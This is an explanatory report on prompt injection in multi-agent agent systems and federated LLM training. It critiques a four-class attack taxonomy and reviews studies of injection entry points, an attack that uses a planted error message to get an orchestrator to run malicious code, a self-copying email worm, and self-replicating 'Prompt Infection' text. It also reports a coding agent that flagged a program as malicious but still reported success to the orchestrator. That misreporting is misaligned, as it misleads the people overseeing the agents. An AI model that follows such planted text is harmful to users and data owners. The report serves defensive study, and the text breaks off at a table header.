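# Prompt injection in multi-agent and federated language-model systems: data leakage, free-riding, disruption and false information

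## Prompt injection, multi-agent systems and federated learning

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. An unauthorised party gets text into the model's input, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. Most early research dealt with single chatbots, but organisations now also share language models, which can let one party's text or training data reach everyone else.

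The sharing takes two main forms. In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents exchange messages and divide a task. In federated learning, several organisations or devices train one model together while each keeps its own data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, considered allied armed forces that train a model by federated learning and described four classes of attack: leakage of secret data, free-riding (taking the benefit of the shared model without contributing), disruption, and the spread of false information. They call all four prompt injection, but whether the name fits depends on how the underlying technologies work.

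### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Anything specific to the task has to be somewhere in that sequence. For example, a screening tool for recruiters might put the developer's rules first, then the recruiter's request, then the text of a candidate's CV. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, where a person would see three documents by three authors.

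In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and in SQL injection an attacker types part of a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with gaps in it and supplies the values for the gaps separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. Because a prompt has no such separation, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf.

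Developers add special markers to the token sequence to identify the developer's system prompt, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, and the output of tools such as web search. They then train the model to give system prompts priority over user messages and to treat tool output as information, not as instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

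Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent role labels internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because only the label varied, the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, using the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the passages of model reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. With all labels removed, they scored 83%. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, so their style had far more influence than the label on how the model represented them.

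Attacks succeed more often when this internal confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least measured confusion to 70% in the group with the most. This correlation could have other causes, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly. They took planted text that imitated a model's reasoning and had another model reword it, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic phrasing. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. To the extent that a machine paraphrase can change style alone, this is good evidence that the attacks succeed because of their style.

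A more theoretical argument comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it uses the same conversion for every token in the input. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the developer wrote it or a stranger did. Suppose now that someone has to guess from an internal representation whether its source was trusted or untrusted, and that the two are equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

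P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error of 5%. The error reaches zero only when there is no overlap at all.

Pant and colleagues also argue that attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw on the others, carries untrusted text into the same computation that determines whether the model refuses a request or uses a tool. They add that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same content in unlimited ways. They conclude that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

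The overlap is certain for raw embeddings, but a model does not decide anything from one token in isolation. Pant and colleagues only assume that the later representations, which take context into account, also overlap, and this is the step that matters most to the proof. The formula also does not show how large the error is in any real model. The theorem rules out a guarantee against failure, but very low failure rates remain possible. It does not apply to systems in which something outside the model, such as an ordinary program with fixed permissions, decides which actions may go ahead.

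### Direct and indirect injection

The recruiter's tool can illustrate both direct and indirect injection. Suppose it has a chat window for applicants' questions, and an applicant types that the tool should mark his application as approved. If the model complies, that is direct injection, because the attacker typed the instruction into the tool himself. Suppose instead that he never uses the tool and hides the same sentence in his CV, in white text on a white page. The recruiter uploads the file, the model reads the sentence along with his job history, and the application moves to the top of the list. This is indirect injection, because the instruction is in content the model reads.

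OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of the company's models, makes the same distinction. In direct attacks, a user tries to override system or developer instructions. In indirect attacks, third-party content is meant to steer an agent beyond what the user asked for. Authority therefore depends on what is being requested. For example, an applicant may well be entitled to ask the tool about working hours but not to change its verdict.

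Indirect injection is the more important form when parties share a system, because the attacker doesn't need access to the model and only has to write something it will later read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 adds that the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection against agents, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful on average, and a simpler rule-based check counted 15.4%. That average includes weaker and older models. The best recent models do much better on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems. On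 that benchmark, Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Fable 5.1 of 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts, while the rates for most frontier models from other developers fell between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts on a slightly different selection of Gray Swan's attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

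The 8.5% figure can't be compared directly with the result of OpenAI's own automated tests, in which GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks. Those tests used different attacks and counted each query separately, whereas an attacker with 15 tries needs only one to work. Gray Swan's attacks also came from contests against other models. Anthropic notes that models typically do worse on attacks tailored to them, so a patient attacker who works on the newest model directly would probably exceed the published success rates.

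### Multi-agent systems

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can look things up, run code or send messages as well as write answers. Developers often give a large job to several agents with separate duties. In the common arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator splits the task, delegates the parts to other agents and combines their answers.

The recruiter's office might use three agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and an email agent. The recruiter asks the orchestrator to invite suitable applicants for a warehouse job to an interview on Tuesday. The orchestrator asks the database agent for everyone with a forklift licence. The database agent searches the records, reads the CVs it finds and sends back a shortlist with a line or two about each person. The orchestrator chooses four names from the shortlist and passes them to the email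 agent with the date and place. The email agent drafts and sends the invitations and reports that it has done so, and the orchestrator tells the recruiter that the task is finished.

In this office, only the database agent can open the records, and only the email agent can send anything outside. The orchestrator can do neither by itself, but the other two act on its messages. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, similarly describe each agent in a multi-agent system by its role, the tools it may use, and a boundary that specifies which other agents may send it messages. Their test system, which is larger, processes financial documents with an orchestrator and five specialist agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output.

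The agents in the example coordinate entirely through text. The database agent's reply becomes part of the orchestrator's input, and the orchestrator is a language model with the weakness described above. If the database agent copies the hidden sentence from the CV into its shortlist, the sentence reaches the orchestrator in an internal message. A filter that checks only external input will miss it. As Paul and Nandy observe, agents cannot reliably distinguish an injected instruction from a legitimate message when both come through the same text channel.

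### Federated learning

Hospitals, banks and defence ministries hold data that would be useful for training a model and that they cannot hand to one another. Federated learning lets them train on all of it without pooling it. Each organisation or device that takes part is a participant (many papers say "client"), and a server called the aggregator combines their work. A federation may consist of a handful of organisations or of a great many phones. One round of training goes like this:

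1. The aggregator sends every participant the current model, that is, its weights: the long list of numbers that determines how the model behaves.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, which changes the weights.
3. Each participant returns the change, called its update. The data stay where they are.
4. The aggregator averages the updates and adds the average to the old weights.

Every participant receives the new model, and the cycle repeats until further rounds bring no improvement. Lee and colleagues describe the same cycle for allied nations, each training on its own military data.

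For n participants who count equally, the fourth step is

w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/n) × [Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ]

Here w(t) is the set of weights at the start of round t, and each update, Δ₁ to Δₙ, is one participant's newly trained weights minus w(t). For example, if a single weight is 0.50 and three participants' training changes it by +0.06, −0.03 and +0.12, the updates sum to 0.15 and average 0.05, so the new value is 0.55. Averaging the three trained values (0.56, 0.47 and 0.62) gives the same result. All three participants receive 0.55, including the one whose training lowered the weight. When participants hold very different amounts of data, aggregators often weight the average by the amount each one holds.

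A language model has billions of such weights, and few participants can afford to train one from scratch. According to *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), federated work on these models therefore concentrates on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights to train. It freezes each large weight matrix W that it adapts and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx. Participants then train and send only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

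### Text at run time, numbers in training

Agents exchange text while the system runs, so an agent may read a planted sentence and act on it at once, with no change to any model's weights. In federated learning, participants exchange numerical updates while the model is still in training, and an aggregator averages them. A planted sentence has no effect on the aggregator because it does not process updates as language. A hostile participant can instead use poisoning, which means corrupting training data or updates so that the trained model misbehaves. The averaged model then carries the effect to the other participants.

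In defining their terms, Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between poisoning, which tampers with training data, and prompt injection, which interferes with the model's reasoning after deployment. Yet they also warn that a single prompt injection can spread its effects throughout "federated AI systems". The effects cannot spread through the averaging procedure alone, because prompting a finished model does not change its weights or any other participant's copy. The warning makes sense if the systems send each other text, or if somebody feeds the model's answers back into its training data.

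Part of the trouble is that people also use "federated" loosely for agents that belong to different organisations and work together by message, such as a manufacturer's purchasing agent that places orders with a supplier's sales agent. This need not involve any joint training. Below, "federated" on its own means joint training, and "agents of different organisations" means the looser arrangement. Organisations could do both, training a model together and then each running agents on it that message one another. They would then have to watch the updates during training and the messages afterwards.

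## The four attack classes and what separates them

In a perspective paper on allied armed forces, first posted in January 2025 and later revised, Lee and colleagues describe four attacks that a federation might face. They report no experiments, name no specific model and estimate no success rates. Their countermeasures, mainly war games between attacking and defending models and a procedure for writing security policy, are also untested. The paper's main contribution is the classification, whose value depends on whether the four classes are distinct.

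### The four scenarios

In secret data leakage, a malicious user, or a group that an enemy has compromised, repeatedly asks the shared model about things it may have stored during training, such as the locations of missiles or the state of a surveillance system. The attackers collect the answers, have experts check them and use the results to write better questions, until they have a large set of classified data. They then use the data to improve their own military models or feed them back into the federation. According to Lee and colleagues, feeding the data back plants "Trojan-like vulnerabilities". A trojan is a hidden change to a model that alters its behaviour when the attacker gives a signal, and it is hard to see how returning true secrets to the training data would create one. It might make the model more likely to repeat those secrets.

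A free-riding member withholds its own data from training but still receives the shared model after every round. In a caption to a diagram of the attack, Lee and colleagues add that the free-rider uses "strategic prompts" to extract military intelligence from the model. It then uses that intelligence to improve its own models. The shared model lacks what it would have learned from the missing data, and allies who suspect uneven sharing trust each other less.

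In a system disruption attack, the attacker first collects updates from the allies' models to establish a baseline. It then inserts prompts that look legitimate but cause subtle errors in the model's reasoning about missions, equipment or conflicts. Finally, it compares the combined model with a private version and adjusts the attack so that hidden biases spread and the allies develop blind spots.

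The baseline is harder to get than this suggests. In ordinary federated learning, a participant sees only the new average and never another participant's update. If all n participants count equally and the attacker knows n, it can subtract its own update:

sum of the others' updates = n × [w(t+1) − w(t)] − own update

In the earlier example, the average of three participants' updates moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.55. The participant whose update was +0.06 can calculate that the other two updates add up to 3 × 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.09, but not that they were −0.03 and +0.12. Any participant can therefore build a baseline for the others combined. In a federation of more than two, a baseline for each of the others would require access to the aggregator or to the traffic sent to it.

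The attacker spreads false information by slipping misleading claims and invented facts into training inputs. It also alters its local dataset and its model's weights, and uses experts to make the falsehoods credible. The poisoned updates then enter the shared model, which passes the errors to every ally. Lee and colleagues expect such a model to hide warnings, distort adversary profiles and mislead planners.

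### Which steps are prompt injection

Lee and colleagues' definition of prompt injection covers only interference after deployment, so it excludes much of what they describe. The table sorts their steps into four techniques: injected instructions, extraction queries (questions meant to make the model reproduce training data), poisoning, and withheld contributions. It omits preparation and analysis, such as the experts' checks, because these do not act on the model.

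| Scenario | Step | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Secret data leakage | Question the shared model repeatedly | Extraction query |
| Secret data leakage | Feed stolen data back into the federation | Poisoning |
| Free-riding | Keep one's own data out of training | Withheld contribution |
| Free-riding | Draw out intelligence with strategic prompts | Extraction query |
| System disruption | Insert prompts that cause reasoning errors | Injected instruction, or poisoning if the prompts go into training data |
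| System disruption | Embed biases that spread to other members | Poisoning |
| False information | Put false claims into training inputs | Poisoning |
| False information | Alter local weights and send the result as an update | Poisoning |

Only one of the eight steps looks like an injected instruction, and Lee and colleagues do not specify whether its prompts go to a running model or into training data. The difference matters because only poisoned training data would spread the errors to the other allies through the shared model.

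Extraction queries are a borderline case of prompt injection. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues classify attacks on machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They use "direct prompting attack" for any attack that a system's main user carries out through its input. Direct prompt injection is the subset in which the input combines the user's instructions with higher-trust ones, such as those of the application's designer. They describe the extraction of training data separately. It can work without any instruction. The attacker types the beginning of a passage that the model has memorised, and the model continues it, sometimes with an email address or a phone number.

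A member of a federation also has less need to override anyone else's instructions. It holds a complete copy of the weights and can run the model with any system prompt, so no other party's instructions outrank its own. If the model was trained to refuse certain questions, the member may still need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around restrictions on a model's output. Its questions would be prompt injection in the strict sense only if the federation ran the model on a shared server with rules about who may learn what.

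Research on backdoors may explain some of the confusion. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that leaves a model behaving normally until a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in its input. *Integration of Large Language Models and Federated Learning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that some studies regard prompt injection as a type of backdoor attack. Three of the papers that Lee and colleagues cite when they introduce prompt injection are also about backdoors, judging by their titles. In both attacks, a piece of text makes a running model misbehave, but a backdoor works only if somebody has tampered with the model beforehand, which prompt injection doesn't require. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the concept of indirect injection, also notes the resemblance, and adds that injection takes less skill and money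 and almost no control over the model.

In their abstract, Lee and colleagues define prompt injection more loosely, as "malicious manipulations of input prompts". This would cover extraction queries, and so most of the leakage scenario. It would not cover withholding data, which involves no prompt, or false information that an attacker puts into training data and weights. So at least one of the four scenarios is not prompt injection under either definition, and another only partly is.

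### The classes as aims

Greshake and colleagues sorted attacks by threat rather than technique so that their list would still apply as techniques and models improved. The four military classes make more sense when read the same way, as a list of things an attacker might want, with prompt injection as one way to get any of them. In the recruiter's office, for example, a hidden sentence in a CV could make the email agent send out other applicants' records, which is leakage. It could have the agents write advertising copy for the applicant's own business at the recruiter's expense, which is free-riding. It could also start a search that never ends, which is disruption, or credit the applicant with a forklift licence he doesn't have, which is false information.

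The advertising copy is an example of resource hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to spend its owner's computing power, accounts or permissions on the attacker's goal. Lee and colleagues do not discuss it. Resource hijacking counts as free-riding only if the term covers people who use a shared system without any right to it, as well as members who fail to contribute. The comparison below uses that wider sense and includes attacks on agents as well as on joint training.

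| | Secret data leakage | Free-riding | System disruption | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | The data's owners and the people the data describe | Members who contribute fully; owners of hijacked agents | Everyone who relies on the system | People who act on the answers |
| What the attacker gains | Secret facts | A model, or work, that others have paid for | A weaker rival | Decisions that suit the attacker |
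| Must the attacker be a member? | No, if outsiders can question the model or plant text | Yes to withhold data; no to hijack an agent | No, though only a member can send its own poisoned updates | No, though only a member can send its own poisoned updates |
| Training or running | Either | Training for withheld data; running for hijacked agents | Either | Either |
| What a victim would notice | Often nothing; perhaps odd queries or outgoing messages in a log | A weaker model than expected; unexplained costs | Delays and failed tasks, unless the errors are subtle | Nothing until someone checks an answer against another source |
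| Measure of success | Share of secret items that the attacker recovers correctly | Benefit received relative to contribution; computing power spent for the attacker | Fall in accuracy or in completed tasks; added delay | Share of answers that contain the attacker's claim |

Outsiders can poison a model as well as plant text for it to read. For example, Vassilev and colleagues explain that publishers of training datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace the pages. A participant that trained on the new pages would then unknowingly send the aggregator a poisoned update.

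Data can also leak before the model is finished. Jiang and colleagues include among the threats to federated language models a server that follows the procedure honestly but tries to reconstruct participants' data from the updates it receives. Lee and colleagues' scenario leaves out this attacker, although the server is better placed than any single ally. A log of suspicious questions may not reveal this attack, because the server doesn't need to ask the model anything. The victim also can't see the questions an ally asks its own copy of the model, because that log stays on the ally's machines.

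The measures in the last row cannot be converted into one another. An attack success rate works well for leakage through an agent, where an attempt either gets the record out or fails. To measure disruption, the experimenter has to know how well the system performs without an attack and decide how large a drop counts. A free-rider in a federation that checks nothing succeeds every time, because the aggregator sends it the model regardless. Its success rate therefore does not measure the harm, which depends on how much the missing data would have improved the model for everyone else.

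### Older classifications

Security specialists have long sorted computer attacks by the property they violate. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that data and programs stay correct, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Vassilev and colleagues use the same division for machine learning but call confidentiality "privacy". For generative models they add a fourth attacker objective, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used.

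They also classify attacks by what the attacker controls: training data, the model itself, documents that the model will read, or only the queries sent to it. This classification is separate from the one by objective, so one technique can serve several objectives. Indirect prompt injection, for instance, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Lee and colleagues combine the two classifications by using the name of one technique for four aims.

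Jiang and colleagues face a similar difficulty in their survey of federated language models. They list prompt injection as a privacy attack but write that it mainly affects the integrity and security of applications. Their table of privacy attacks gives references for jailbreaking and data reconstruction but none for prompt injection.

Of the four military classes, leakage corresponds to confidentiality and false information to integrity. Despite its name, the disruption scenario does not match NIST's definition of an availability attack, which requires interference with other users' timely and consistent access to the system. Lee and colleagues describe a model that keeps answering but makes subtle mistakes. If those mistakes serve the attacker's purpose, NIST would classify the attack as a violation of integrity. Under NIST's definition, none of the four scenarios is clearly an attack on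 availability.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues draw this line elsewhere. They list six threats from indirect injection: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Loss of availability includes blocking the whole service or one of its functions, and slowing it down with a time-consuming task. It also includes secretly corrupting search queries or results so that the model makes things up, which is much closer to the military scenario. Manipulated content covers false summaries, hidden sources and undisclosed advertising, so it corresponds to false information. The two categories differ in whether the attacker degrades the service or uses it to deliver a message, and the same wrong answer could do either.

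Three of the six threats have no clear counterpart among the military classes. Fraud includes steering users to scam websites, which false information might cover, but also getting them to hand over passwords. Intrusion means gaining unauthorised access to systems through the model, and malware includes prompts that copy themselves from one user's email to another's. Lee and colleagues mention "unauthorized actions" in their definition of prompt injection, but none of their scenarios contains one. They seem to have in mind a model that answers questions, and their list is incomplete for agents with access to payments or files.

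Free-riding fits badly into all of these schemes. A member that withholds its data breaks no confidentiality, because it receives only the model that the federation sends it. It alters nobody's data, and the service keeps running. If it sends an empty update to appear active, it shrinks the average update. With ten equal participants, one of them idle, the step is nine tenths of the average among the other nine. This slows training but does not push it in a direction the attacker has chosen. Misuse enablement doesn't apply either, because the free-rider may use the model exactly as the alliance intended.

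NIST's glossary has no entry for free-riding because it covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, while a free-rider exploits an agreement among the members of a federation. The closest entry is model extraction, in which someone queries a company's model to build a working imitation. Like free-riding, this gives the attacker the benefit of training that others paid for, but NIST classifies it as a privacy attack. Members of a federation have no reason to attempt it, since they already have the weights.

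Resource hijacking is easier to classify. Greshake and colleagues would probably call it intrusion, and Vassilev and colleagues treat hijacking an agent to perform an attacker's task as an integrity violation.

Surveys of federated language models also leave free-riding out of their lists of attacks. Jiang and colleagues do not include it among the threats they identify. Chen and colleagues divide attacks into security threats (poisoning and backdoors) and privacy threats (several ways to infer or reconstruct training data). They discuss unequal contributions under incentives, because participants have different amounts of data and computing power and a federation has to match rewards to what each one puts in and gets out. They add that incentive schemes designed for smaller models do not carry over directly to language models because language models are larger.

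An advantage of this treatment is that a rule about minimum contributions can deal with a small country that has little data and a large one that is holding back, without deciding which is an attacker. The two may send very similar updates. Lee and colleagues count only the large one as free-riding because they require the withholding to be deliberate, but an update does not reveal intent.

### Where the classes overlap

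Lee and colleagues write that free-riding "mirrors secret data leakage" because the free-rider improves its own models with data stolen from the federation. But the free-rider receives only the model, and it obtains secret data only if it also extracts them. The strategic prompts in the caption add this extraction, and without them free-riding resembles data leakage much less.

A better argument for the comparison is that the allies shared the experience that shaped the model on condition that everyone did the same. A member that breaks this condition gains something of military value that it had no right to, even if it learns no secrets.

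Still, data leakage and free-riding are distinct classes because either can occur without the other, although one attacker can easily do both. An ally could contribute all its data and also extract missile locations from the model. Another could contribute nothing and use the model only to translate field manuals. Checks on contributions might catch the free-rider but would miss the ally extracting secrets. A model that had memorised no secrets would prevent that extraction, but the free-rider could still use it without contributing.

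The boundary between disruption and false information is less clear. Chen and colleagues separate untargeted poisoning, which makes a model less useful in general, from backdoors, which make it produce an output the attacker wants. The military classes could be separated in a similar way, by whether the attacker cares which wrong answer the system gives. An attacker who wants a rival's planning tool to fail will accept any error, but one who wants the rival to believe that a harbour is undefended needs a particular error.

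Lee and colleagues' disruption scenario falls between these cases. An attacker who creates a blind spot about one type of radar has chosen the subject but may not care how the model gets it wrong. Whether this counts as disruption or false information is partly a matter of convention. An experiment that measured only overall accuracy could miss the attack, because the model would still do well on every other subject.

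Free-riding also differs in kind from the other three classes. A victim could in principle observe leakage, disruption or false information without knowing who caused it, but recognising free-riding requires knowing what the members owed each other or who had permission to use the system. Its two forms, withholding data and hijacking an agent, have little in common technically. The first requires membership but no hostile input, while an outsider can do the second with a planted instruction. If a hijacked agent uses up its owner's budget and this stops the owner's own work, the attack is both free-riding and disruption.

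## How an injected instruction spreads from agent to agent

The hidden sentence in a CV has to get through the database agent and the orchestrator before it can make the recruiter's email agent do anything, and the attack can fail at either step. An attacker can improve the odds by planting the text in a better place, or by writing it so that every agent that reads it passes it on.

### Entry points

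Paul and Nandy list 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system. They tried each one with 50 planted texts on their six-agent financial system. The agents had instructions in their system prompts to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy counted an attempt as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

| Entry point and average rate | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
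| User input, 19% | Override the orchestrator's instructions | 22% |
| | Imitate the format of system text | 18% |
| | Redefine the task partway through | 16% |
| Tool output, 43% | Put instructions in a retrieved document | 48% |
| | Put instructions in another program's reply | 44% |
| | Add fields to a tool's output that carry instructions | 38% |
| | Put instructions in a tool's description | 42% |
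| Messages between agents, 31% | Put instructions in a compromised agent's answer | 36% |
| | Send answers so long that they crowd out the system prompt | 28% |
| | Format a message like system text | 34% |
| | Request subtasks from agents outside the planned chain | 26% |
| Orchestrator, 28% | Send tasks to the wrong agent | 32% |
| | Corrupt the combined result | 28% |
| | Keep a compromised task from ending | 24% |

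Tool output was the weakest point. The retrieval and code agents have to read large amounts of outside material, where a planted instruction blends in.

Paul and Nandy ran every attack on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported only the highest rate for each attack, so no single model was necessarily this vulnerable to all of them. The researchers also reworked texts that failed in early rounds. With 50 attempts, a rate of 36% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the ranking of attacks within a category means little.

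The rates for internal messages are also hard to interpret because an outsider has to compromise an agent before sending one. Paul and Nandy do not specify whether the 36% for a compromised agent's answer includes that first step. If it doesn't, and the two steps are independent, an attacker who starts with a poisoned document would succeed in about 17% of attempts (0.48 × 0.36).

None of the 14 attacks goes through shared memory, the files or databases in which agents keep notes for later. Memory still matters because text saved there remains after the task ends. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, analysed the source code of three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 places where an agent could save text that the framework would later load into a model's input. In the attack they describe, an agent saves planted text, the framework later feeds it back to a model,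 and the model takes a risky action. The saved text does no harm until a model reads it again. Attackers favour the task list that some frameworks check on a timer, because the framework then loads the text without anyone having to click on anything.

Of the 31 places, 26 feed the user prompt and 5 feed the system prompt. Agents obeyed planted text more often when it arrived in the user prompt, even though developers train models to give system prompts priority. Zha and Wang give no figures for the difference. They suggest it arises because models treat user text as a request to act on now and system text as background, and because text near the end of the input has more influence.

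The orchestrator's routing is a target because it depends on what the other agents report. If one of them reports an error, the orchestrator looks for another way to finish the job. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) exploited this by planting a false error message in a file or web page to make it seem that the content could be opened only by running it as a program. The agent that read the file passed the message to the orchestrator, which then asked a different agent to run the file. This gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

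The tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller versions of both, using five orchestrators from three frameworks. The attack from a web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. Those are the published averages across models; a simple mean of the rates listed for each model gives 49% to 77%. Standard injection texts from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on the same systems.

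Triedman and colleagues treat their attack as something other than prompt injection. Under this report's definition it is still indirect injection, because the false error contains a stranger's instruction and the system follows it. The agent that reads the file can be working properly and only reports what it found. In several runs the coding agent even recognised the program as malicious and added warnings to it, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which had the program run.

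An attacker can also influence which agent gets a task without injecting an instruction. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4o and a Gemini model chose agents for 106 flight-booking requests. The models chose by reading agent cards, the published descriptions that agents consult before delegating work. When one card repeated the standard description three times, the models picked its agent 89.6% of the time on average.

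### The email worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one out of ordinary text. Their targets were email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for stored texts that resemble the current request and adds them to the model's input. The worm spreads in four steps:

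1. The attacker sends an email that contains the planted text, and the recipient's assistant stores it with the rest of the mail.
2. Later the recipient asks the assistant to draft a message, and the search retrieves the attacker's email along with others.
3. The model writes a normal message, adds private details from the other emails, and copies the planted text in full.
4. The next recipient's assistant stores that message, and the cycle begins again.

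The planted text has three components: a jailbreak *j*, an instruction *r* to replicate the text, and a malicious task *m*. If G is the model, ‖ joins pieces of text, and *a* and *b* are harmless passages, then

G(a ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ b) → a′ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p ‖ b′

where *p* is the result of the malicious task, such as a list of private details. All three components reappear in the output, so the output is itself a new attack. The harmless text around them can change every time.

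The worm can spread only if the search retrieves the attacker's email, so its success depends on how closely that email resembles later requests and on how many emails the assistant retrieves. In tests with a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, the worm compromised about one new assistant for every five emails that the model generated. A later version of the research, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected client compromises 20 more within one to three days. At the earlier rate, that would take about 100 generated emails, so the later result implies either very busy mailboxes or a more effective worm. The researchers attacked an assistant they had built themselves, not a commercial product.

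### Prompt Infection

In October 2024, Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, applied the same idea to agents that work together on one task. Their planted text has four parts:

- **Hijacking** makes the agent drop its original instructions.
- **The payload** assigns a job to each agent according to its role and tools.
- **The data field** is a note that grows as each agent adds what it has found.
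- **Self-replication** makes the agent copy the whole text into its message to the next agent.

In the recruiter's office, the infected database agent would write the applicants' phone numbers into the data field and send everything to the orchestrator. The orchestrator would copy everything to the email agent, which would send the completed field to the attacker. No agent could do this alone, because none can both open the records and send messages outside.

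Lee and Tiwari describe the effect on the system as a collapse. Normally each agent performs its own function on the previous agent's output. Once the injected text has spread, every agent performs the same function, which is to follow the text's instructions for its role and pass the text on. In scams and similar attacks, the text instructs the last agent to output the attacker's message without the copying instruction, so the user doesn't see where the message came from.

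For the main experiment, Lee and Tiwari wrote 120 user requests involving emails, PDFs and web pages. They paired each request with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and links to malware), which gave 360 pairs. They tested data theft separately with invented personal records. That attack succeeded only if it compromised the agent that read the document, the agent that read the records and the agent that wrote the code to send the records out.

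They ran these attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with global messaging, where every agent sees the complete message history, and with local messaging, where an agent sees only part of what its predecessors wrote. For comparison, they also tested planted text that told the first agent to repeat an instruction to the second but didn't ask any agent to copy it further.

Under global messaging, copying helped with scams, manipulated content and malware. The success rate was 13.92% higher than without copying for GPT-4o and about three times as high for GPT-3.5. Copying also helped data theft with three agents, but with more agents the version without copying did better by an average of 8.48%. Lee and Tiwari argue that this is because data theft already requires the agents to fetch, transfer and process records, and reproducing a long text at every step gives them more chances to make mistakes.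 Copying also does little to spread the instruction further when every agent can read the full history.

Local messaging reduced the success of self-copying attacks by about 20%, because the injected text stops spreading when one agent fails to pass it on. For example, if each of five agents copies the text correctly nine times out of ten, it gets through all five only 59% of the time. Attacks that didn't copy themselves did even worse and rarely compromised more than two agents.

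Qiao and colleagues saw something similar in a group chat of small Llama 3 agents. In one run, an agent gave away a secret it was supposed to keep, but the two other agents, which had no instruction to repeat it, did not. This small test doesn't contradict Prompt Infection, but it suggests that sensitive text won't necessarily spread through a group just because every agent can read it.

In Lee and Tiwari's chart of why self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o ignored 66% of the failed attacks and GPT-3.5 ignored 9%. They present these figures as shares of all self-copying attacks and conclude that GPT-4o resists better. Triedman and colleagues describe Prompt Infection as succeeding more than 80% of the time with GPT-4o. If so, fewer than 20% of attacks failed, and GPT-4o ignored fewer than about 13% of all attacks.

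The chart shows that when an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored it. GPT-3.5 more often tried to comply and made a mistake, such as copying the text incompletely. The 66% and 9% do not show which model ignored more attacks overall, because that also depends on how often attacks on each model failed.

### The speed of infection

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town in which GPT-4o agents met in random pairs and talked. They started with one infected agent and counted the turns until all the agents were infected. If each agent has one conversation per turn, an infected agent can infect at most one other, so the number of infected agents can at most double each turn. After t turns, at most 2ᵗ agents are infected, so infecting all N agents in a town takes at least log₂ N turns.

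| Agents | Minimum turns | Reported turns | Minimum as share of agents | Reported as share of agents | Reported ÷ minimum |
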